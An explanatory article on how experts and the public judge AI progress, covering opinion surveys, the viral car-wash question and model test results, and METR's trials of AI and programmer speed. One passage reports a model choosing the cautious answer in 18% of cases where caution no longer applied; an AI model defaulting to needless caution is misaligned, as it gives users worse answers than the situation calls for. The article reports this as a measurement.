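# Expert opinion on the state of AI, and how lay readers can judge AI progress

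## What "the state of the art" means, and where experts and the public differ

The state of the art in artificial intelligence (AI) is the best performance that any system has shown on a given kind of task at a given date. Different systems may lead on different tasks, and the best performance changes quickly. People outside the field mostly learn about the state of the art from products they have tried, expert surveys and forecasts, and charts of test results. These sources often disagree, partly because of differences in vocabulary. Someone who says AI can't do sums and someone who says it does advanced mathematics may have used different programs, or the same program with different settings.

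### Models, products and tests

Most current arguments about AI concern large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date.

Almost everyone uses AI models through products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which companies build around one or more models. The free version of a product often runs on a weaker model or has tighter limits than the paid one. Some products also choose the model automatically and use a cheaper one for questions that look easy, so two people who type the same words may unknowingly get answers from different models.

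A model's performance also depends on how much work it does before answering. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps first, which costs more, and users or developers can often set how much of this work it does. A model with tools such as web search, a calculator or a place to run code can do things that the model alone can't. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a society of AI researchers, describes one common arrangement in the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Ordinary search software first collects documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer from them. Without those documents, the model can draw only on what it learned in training.

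Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, and the harness can change the score considerably. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any one try, then three independent tries and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer raise that chance to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the true gain is usually smaller. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the 78% will expect too much from one question typed into a chat window.

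### Four claims that people run together

"AI can now do this" may be a claim about capability, meaning what the best system can do at all. One well-documented success is enough to establish that, but it is almost no evidence of reliability, which is how often the system succeeds. The gap between capability and reliability grows with the length of the job. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, will finish a job of twenty such steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). So a system can be the state of the art at a task and still be a poor choice for doing it unsupervised.

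How widely people use AI is a separate matter from how capable it is, since people may use a mediocre system more than a capable one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and 24% used them daily. The other half had no personal experience of chatbots from which to judge AI.

Experts can be badly wrong about how often people use AI today. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the US polling organisation Pew, gave an example in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Nearly 80% of the AI experts Pew surveyed thought that people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of US adults said they did. Some of this large gap may be the public's error, since people don't always notice the AI inside a navigation app or a list of recommendations.

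Claims about the future are the hardest to check. Forecasts depend on an assumption about whether a trend will continue, and today's test results cannot confirm that assumption.

### Who counts as an expert

Journalists use "AI expert" for people in quite different jobs, who see different things and have different interests.

Researchers who publish on AI know the methods and how they fail, but many work on approaches other than language models, and a boom in one approach can draw money and students away from the rest. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. They may be right, but many of them have a professional stake in the answer.

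Staff at AI laboratories have the most current evidence of what AI can do, because they can use models months before the public does and without the limits of a consumer product. They also have a financial interest in other people believing in AI, through their salaries and often through shares. Independent evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Epoch AI, know the conditions under which a model was tested, which few outsiders do. They have less money at stake, but they may need a laboratory's goodwill to get early access, and their work also seems more important if people think AI is important.

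Economists study output, hiring and wages, so they can notice when an impressive capability fails to produce useful work. But their data arrive late and often reflect the models of a year or two ago. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually about world events. Their reputations depend on being right, so they gain little from AI looking strong or weak. However, skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology they know only as outsiders.

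### The gap that Pew measured

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of experts with the public. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a standing panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. For the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, found email addresses for those in the US, and received 1,013 responses between August and October. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew had no census of AI experts to weight these responses against, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

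Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Of the public, 17% did. Experts were also much likelier to expect a personal benefit (76% against 24%), although a third of the public said that they weren't sure. Stanford HAI, in its *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on the field from Stanford University, breaks the gap down by subject:

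| Share expecting a positive effect over 20 years | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

These are Pew's 2024 answers again, so citing both Pew and the AI Index for them counts the same evidence twice. The Index also reports other polls. In a 2025 Elon University survey, 48% of US adults and 30% of experts expected AI to do more harm than good to people's decision-making by 2035. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025 and found that 59% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while 52% said the products made them nervous. The pessimism Pew found among the US public is therefore partly specific to the US.

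The size of the gap between experts and the public depends partly on which experts were surveyed. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Weighting men and women equally would lower the expert figure from 56% to about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Experts' answers also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working in business.

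None of this measures whether the public knows what AI can do. Pew asked about AI's effects, and a person can expect AI to do harm because they think it is extremely capable. *The three realities of AI*, from Axios, describes "resisters" who understand the technology and reject it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 63% of US adults said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, which would be surprising if the public thought AI was weak. The public and the experts also gave similar answers to the question closest to reliability. In 2024, 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

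Survey respondents may also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults on which technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Second Raven, attributes the contrast between two 2025 US polls to the term's loose meaning. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew found 50% concerned and only 10% excited. The poll questions also differed, so the meaning of "AI" is probably only part of the explanation.

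### What people think current systems can do

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how AI compares with people. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% worse, while on creativity 25% said better and 37% worse. Asked about thinking in general, 33% put AI above the average person and 29% put it below.

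The results on complex reasoning and on thinking in general are close to a tie, given a margin of error of about four points. They also partly reflect views of politicians. YouGov included public figures in the comparison, and 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to say so. The poll did not include experts or specify which AI it meant, so some respondents may have pictured a free chatbot and others a frontier model.

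Another survey had the advantage of asking questions with a more or less correct answer. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults in August 2025, and Punya Mishra analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Only 28% knew that a chatbot produces its reply by guessing which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. About half (51%) knew that chatbots make things up. Regular users did no better than others on the question of how a chatbot produces its reply.

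The marking was a little harsh, since a chatbot with web search does look things up before it writes. Still, someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database will trust its facts too much, because a database doesn't invent entries. They may also expect too little of it on a problem that nobody has solved before, because a database has no entry for that. Mishra warns only about the misplaced trust. The low expectation is an inference that the survey did not test.

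### Which way the error runs

Many AI researchers think that claims about AI tend to be exaggerated. The AAAI panel of 24 experienced researchers devoted a chapter of its March 2025 report to the subject, led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), he argues that AI has gone through repeated cycles of inflated hopes since the 1950s, and that the present cycle differs because it has reached the general public, who lack the means to judge the claims. He gives the example of researchers who prepared for truck drivers to be displaced by self-driving trucks, based on predictions of when the trucks would arrive that turned out far too optimistic.

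The chapter's headline figure is that 79% of respondents disagreed with the statement "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development." AAAI's whole survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Only 36% chose to answer the questions on perception, so the 79% represents about 135 of the roughly 170 people who cared enough about the topic to answer, or 28% of the full sample. The chapter warns of this self-selection.

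The statement also doesn't specify whose perception is wrong, or in which direction. A researcher who thought the public was unaware of recent progress would have disagreed just as firmly as one who was tired of hype. According to the chapter, the result means that perception is "overblown". A follow-up question gives that interpretation some support, since 74% agreed that hype was driving the directions of AI research. But the question asked how the mismatch was hindering research, so it assumed both the mismatch and the harm, and hype among funders and companies can distort research whatever the public believes. The answers also date from 2025 at the latest and concern systems that newer ones have since surpassed.

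Others think the public underrates AI. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, says that many people judge it by one session with ChatGPT's free tier. The YouGov poll is loosely consistent with this, since people who use AI a lot rate it higher than those who rarely or never do, but the result would look the same if people who already thought well of AI used it more. Yam told Wiblin that most people don't think AI is oversold: 21% said that people make AI a bigger deal than it is, 36% said a smaller deal, and 36% said people get it about right.

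Brooks's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Pew's data. If hype had influenced the public more than the experts, the public should be more excited about AI, but it is much less excited. Even for truck drivers, 62% of Pew's experts expected fewer jobs within 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. Perhaps hype has influenced the experts too, or perhaps they expect self-driving trucks to arrive, but later than predicted.

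The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Brooks is mostly worried about promises for the near future, while Karpathy is mostly concerned with what the best systems can already do. A person can trust a chatbot's facts too readily and also underestimate what a frontier model with good tools can do. The evidence that people trust chatbots too readily is fairly good. The evidence that they underestimate the best systems is weaker, because none of these polls asked people whether the best system can complete a specific task and then checked the answer. The closest available evidence is a set of forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts mostly predicted faster progress than the public did.

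## A free chatbot's mistakes and what they show about the best systems

People who think the public underrates AI often point to cases where a free chatbot gets something easy wrong and its users conclude that AI in general is weak. The best-known recent case is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. People told chatbots that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

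The answers varied from the start. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, a report by 柯 (2026) for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, describes a local influencer who asked ChatGPT and Gemini whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and added a joke about washing the car by willpower. Some readers replied that their ChatGPT had answered correctly.

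### Why the question trips a model

In most text about short trips, people walk 50 metres rather than drive. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly this association affects the answer. They used seven models whose inner workings are public, so they could read the exact probability of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop.

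Distance made a large difference to all seven models' answers to the car-wash question. It would have made none if those answers depended on the car having to be there. The preference for walking faded with distance much as it did when the trip was for coffee, and the purpose of the trip only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking however Li and colleagues phrased the question, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Those six would therefore give the right answer for a car wash 10 kilometres away, but mainly because of the distance.

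The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. It reasoned like the others, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, or 71%. Mentioning a car wash instead divided those odds by about 12 on average, which leaves the probability of walking at roughly 17%.

The models that fail usually have the relevant knowledge. For *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, and it was wrong every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. When Jo told it in advance that the car was parked in the driveway, it answered correctly only 6 times out of 20. When Jo instructed it to write down the situation and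 the task before recommending anything, it answered correctly 17 times. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures, as getting the person there. This was a small study of one model by one author, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found something similar across several models. When the misleading framing was removed from similar questions, models that had failed could often supply the missing fact.

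### Which models failed

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports the largest early test, which Wunderlich ran for Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one service. He asked each model the question once and made it choose between "walk" and "drive". Only 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

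The results don't follow the usual ranking of models. The five models with perfect scores included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best available, but also the older and much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on the first run, reasoning that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the drive. On the next ten runs it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

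Wunderlich also had a polling service ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. The other 28.5% presumably know how a car wash works, and probably answered quickly without paying much attention. A similar explanation seems fair for a model that answers without working through any steps first.

Ten runs are also too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.8¹⁰). Grok 4 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but it recommended walking in Opper's later poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, which asked 35 models the question once each. Of those models, 22 favoured walking and 12 favoured driving.

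Neither test used the products that most people use. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, did so in May 2026, asking a nearly identical question once in each setting of the consumer apps. The results for some of the better-known models were:

| Model | Wunderlich, February 2026, ten runs | Opper, later poll, one run | chorrocks, May 2026, one run per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 right | right | – |
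| GPT-5.2 | 0 right | wrong | wrong, but right with reasoning on |
| GPT-5.4 | – | wrong | wrong with reasoning on or off |
| GPT-5.5 | – | right | wrong, but right with reasoning on |
| Grok 4 | 10 right | wrong | – |
| Grok 4.3 | – | wrong | wrong in the default setting, right in two others |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 right | right | right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | wrong | right |

Newer models did not steadily improve on this question. In a second, smaller poll by Opper, GPT-5.5 recommended walking and Grok 4.3 recommended driving, each reversing its answer from the first poll. Claude Opus 4.8 got it right.

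ChatGPT's results depended a good deal on whether reasoning was switched on. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, had attributed most failures to smaller models or to models with reasoning off in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. His explanation doesn't cover every case, since Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in chorrocks's *The Carwash Test* with reasoning on as well as off. A paid subscription didn't guarantee a correct answer either. According to the test's method page, the ChatGPT runs used the paid Plus plan, yet all four ChatGPT models that chorrocks tried with reasoning off (GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5) gave the wrong answer.

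In the same IBM article, Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said that the question would no longer work because models had since learned it. This was too optimistic, since models later failed it, but the question's fame does make right answers harder to interpret. In Opper's first poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro searched the web, and its answer described the question as a well-known test of AI reasoning.

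New questions of the same type avoid this problem. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which changing one fact reverses the right answer. For example, a customer who only wants to buy a gift card from the car wash can walk. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the hidden requirement applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where the requirement no longer applied, so some of its right answers may reflect a habit of caution. Across ten models, accuracy was still lowest on the car-wash type of question, in which something has to be physically present. It was 73% on those questions and at least 92% on every other type. GPT-5.4 got only 47% of the car-wash type right.

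Wu and colleagues report much worse results. On their 1,145 questions, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. But they built the set by rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, and discarding the rest. The low score shows that such failures are easy to find if one looks for them. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will meet one.

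### Karpathy's explanation

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy used the car-wash question as an example in a widely shared post about the growing gap in how people understand AI. The first of his two reasons for the gap was that many people judge AI by ChatGPT's free tier, often as it was a year earlier. They laughed at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing the question, while programmers were using systems that could work alone for an hour and reorganise a large program.

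The voice mode misled people about the state of the art because it ran on a much older and weaker model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, points out that people expect an AI they can speak with to be the most advanced one. When he wrote, the voice mode gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended, which fits a model from the time of GPT-4o. Models can be wrong about themselves, but users have few other ways to find out which model they are using.

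The test results only partly support Karpathy's first reason. Some of the failing models were old, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were recent when Wunderlich tested them, and GPT-5.5 failed in a paid product with reasoning off. The settings explain the failures at least as much as the model's price or age does.

Karpathy's second reason explains why even a recent, expensive model can fail at something easy. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the largest gains have come in areas where a computer can check the answer. In these areas, developers can train a model by having it attempt a problem many times while a program checks each attempt, for instance by running its code or comparing its result with a known solution. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct attempts more likely. Developers can repeat this on an enormous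 scale without paying anyone to mark the work. Advice, writing and consulting can't be checked automatically in this way, so progress there has been slower and is harder to measure.

The car-wash question has a checkable answer, and a developer could write thousands like it. But someone has to think of that type of question first, and commercial customers are more likely to ask for working software. A model's abilities can therefore be very uneven. Anyone who concludes from the car-wash answer that a model can't program is assuming that the two abilities go together, as they would in a person.

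Karpathy is an unusual user. Axios reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a job over many steps instead of answering one question. Even his impressions have gone out of date quickly. In October 2025, he said agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but by December agents wrote about 80% of it. If an expert's view of the state of the art can go out of date within three months, a lay reader's experience from the previous year is not much of a guide.

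### Free and paid versions

Few people had paid for an AI product when the car-wash question spread. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in June 2025 that 3% of AI users were paying subscribers, according to Eadicicco's February 2026 CNN article, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*. A partner at Menlo, which has invested in Claude's maker, Anthropic, told Eadicicco that he expected the share to change quickly. When the article appeared, people generally had to pay to use agents. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for instance, required a subscription of at least $20 a month.

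Many subscribers also left the stronger models unused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5 launched that month. Just after the launch, the shares were 7% and 24%, probably largely because GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself.

Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports estimates that Karpathy made in October 2026. He thinks that about 6 billion people have barely used language models, 1 to 2 billion use free tools, about 20 million use frontier models professionally in programming and mathematics, and 5,000 have access to the most advanced systems inside the laboratories. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* stresses that these figures are deliberately rough and don't come from a survey. Karpathy also concedes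 that most professionals still see only a modest benefit, so a better product evidently doesn't impress everyone who has it.

James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford HAI, told Eadicicco that he doesn't see a big difference between free and paid AI. This is partly because companies quickly move advanced features to the free tier. That same week, Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it said came close to the Opus models that only subscribers could use. Others she interviewed disagreed. Emily DeJeu, who teaches the use of AI in business at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "misguided" to judge what AI can do from free services alone. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free tier to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid tier to a seasoned one. He thought the free tier was good at summaries, but that in-depth research and sophisticated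 documents usually required payment.

Landay's view fits short questions and answers fairly well, and chorrocks's results for paying ChatGPT users are consistent with it. It fits agents less well, because a person who has never given an AI an hour-long job hasn't seen how well it does one. If features do reach free users quickly, those users' old impressions also go out of date, and they can update them at no cost by trying again.

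A product's name is a poor guide to which version someone has used. In July 2026, OpenAI released three models of different strength under the name GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Sol was the flagship, Terra was for everyday work and Luna was the cheapest. Someone who says "I tried GPT-5.6 and it failed" could mean any of them.

### The disappointment with GPT-5

The launch of GPT-5 showed that paying customers can misjudge progress too. Expectations had grown for more than two years since GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. On launch day, OpenAI also removed older models from ChatGPT's menu, including GPT-4o, whose warmer style many people liked. It restored GPT-4o for subscribers after complaints. The system that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model failed for part of that first day, and Altman acknowledged that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.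 People who already used OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released that April, had less reason to be impressed than people who came from GPT-4.

Most of these complaints concerned the product or the size of the latest step, and neither is a good measure of the longer trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a better one because it combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI scores the best model of June 2024 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. That gain of 20 points in 14 months is about 17 points a year, close to the 15 or so that Epoch gives as the trend since 2024. The pace is slower if measured from OpenAI's o1, which scored about 142 in December 2024; the rise from there to GPT-5 was about 12 points a year. Either way, progress had continued at roughly its usual rate while many users concluded that it had stalled.

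GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. A reader whose impression of AI dates from the launch of GPT-5 has missed 17 points of progress in 13 months, slightly less than the 20-point gap between the best model of June 2024 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was by then about as far behind the best model as a leading model from the second half of 2024 had been behind GPT-5 at its launch.

An average over many benchmarks can rise even if some abilities don't improve. Epoch gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156, six points above GPT-5, and tested GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting. But GPT-5.4 failed the car-wash question in the ChatGPT app even with reasoning on, while GPT-5 usually got it right in Wunderlich's test.

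### How much one wrong answer proves

A screenshot of a wrong answer shows that the system can fail, but not how often. If a chatbot got the car-wash question right 99% of the time and a million people tried it, about 10,000 of them would have a mistake to post, while the rest would have little reason to post their correct answers.

Repeated tests are much better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all ten of Wunderlich's repeat runs and all 20 of Jo's runs without extra instructions, so it was clearly unreliable on this question when used that way. Li and colleagues found that it was right 60% of the time on a wider set of questions in which something has to be physically present. Someone using the same model with the same settings for practical advice should therefore check whether the plan would work. These results are weak evidence about the same model with better instructions, which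 raised its score to 17 out of 20 in Jo's tests. They are even weaker evidence about whether a different system, with tools and an hour to work, can reorganise a large program.

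## How well users judge AI from their own experience

People who use AI for hours every day have much more evidence about it than someone who has only seen a screenshot of one wrong answer. But a 2025 trial with experienced programmers showed that users can still be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

### METR's trial with programmers

METR ran the trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and help improve). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

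The developers completed 246 real tasks for the trial, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. Before starting a task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and prohibited it on the other 110. People normally use AI for the tasks that suit it, so without random assignment, a comparison of times would partly reflect differences between the tasks. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time.

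The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would have predicted 1 hour 31 minutes beforehand and estimated 1 hour 36 minutes afterwards.

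The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is much clearer that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even at the bottom of that interval the tasks took slightly longer with AI, and the developers thought they had taken a fifth less time. Outside experts were further off. METR gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

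The slowdown is weak evidence about programmers today, because the tools tested are out of date and these developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. Even at the time, AI sped up work in other settings. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, although their confidence interval was also wide. METR's trial is still useful because it showed that experienced users couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

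### Why the feeling and the clock disagree

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged the effect of AI.

Users can misjudge how much time AI saves them partly because they don't do the same task both with and without it. A developer who finishes a job with AI in two hours has to guess how long it would have taken without it. It is easy to notice AI writing code in seconds, but harder to notice the time lost in small pieces. METR's screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so a good deal of the checking went to suggestions they didn't use.

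People may also mistake an easier task for a shorter one. Some developers in METR's study said working with AI took less effort, though Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether this contributed to the slowdown. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea more plausible. It reports three studies, with 2,691 people in total, on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them either alone or with a chatbot.

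The first group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. As in METR's trial, people predicted fairly accurately how long they would take alone (99 seconds, against an actual 94). They expected to take 43 seconds with AI, but those who used it took 86. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, largely because they had to write or paste in a prompt. But people using AI reported less mental effort, 1.74 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.36 for those working alone. Anyone who judged time by effort would have overestimated how much time AI saved.

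Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the study shows an average error but not which people made it. It also doesn't cover jobs that take an hour or a week. Its third experiment bears on whether users learn from experience. People who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone, and they were more likely to believe that AI was faster. This was a single session, and months of use may teach people more. However, METR's developers had typically used language models for tens to hundreds of hours before the trial, and they still misjudged how AI affected their speed. They were free to work without it, so they would presumably have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down.

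This makes surveys of users hard to interpret. The technology newsletter Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, in which 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. The developers in METR's study would probably have said something similar. Platformer thinks some of the reported gain is an illusion but doubts that all of it is, partly because daily users are more likely to pay for the best tools.

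### METR's second attempt

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They completed more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the estimates unreliable.

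The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without it, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

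Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR also found it harder to measure how long tasks took, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

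The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it speeds them up, because the refusal depends on the same kind of impression that misled the first group. In the first trial, developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Even if someone who expects a tenfold saving is wrong by the same factor, the true saving is still more than sixfold. METR's conclusion that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 therefore seems reasonable, though the later trial can't show by how much. It also can't show whether developers have become better at judging AI's effect on their speed, because that would require a reliable measurement to compare with their impressions.

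In a later survey between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work, rather than how much faster they did it. The two can differ a lot. For example, AI might build a chart in an hour that would have taken a day by hand. The work is several times faster, but the gain in value may be small if nobody would have spent a day on it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, respondents reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR's own researchers reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the earlier result, or AI may have been less useful for their work.

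### From one answer to the next

Users also have to guess how well AI will do on tasks they haven't given it yet. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

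For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. Mistakes had more influence than successes. A statistical model fitted to the judgements predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary use, since the survey favoured pairs of questions that were likely to change people's minds.

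Successes can still make people overconfident. After Llama-2 70B solved a puzzle about footballers swapping positions, for instance, people were more confident that it would solve an almost identical one, but it failed. Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. When wrongly trusting a model counted as no worse than missing a chance to use it, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last. The eight scores were very close in the second case (0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1), so this is only mild evidence that better models are riskier to trust. It does show that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to judge.

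Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these errors because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They tested this assumption by giving ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

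Participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on these problems. When the share of people who had failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, the 222 participants judging a person put the chance of success about 6.5 points lower. The 911 judging ChatGPT put it about 3.2 points lower, when the correct difference was almost zero. Participants also revised their prediction for one problem after seeing the result on another. A failure lowered their expectations more if that problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

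Judging ability by failures on easy problems works well for people. Suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20% and 90%. A teacher who starts with no idea which student is which should be 91% sure that one who fails an easy problem is the weak one, but only 64% sure after a failure on a hard problem. ChatGPT 3.5 failed easy and hard problems about equally often, so its failure on an easy problem was no better evidence of its ability than its failure on a hard one.

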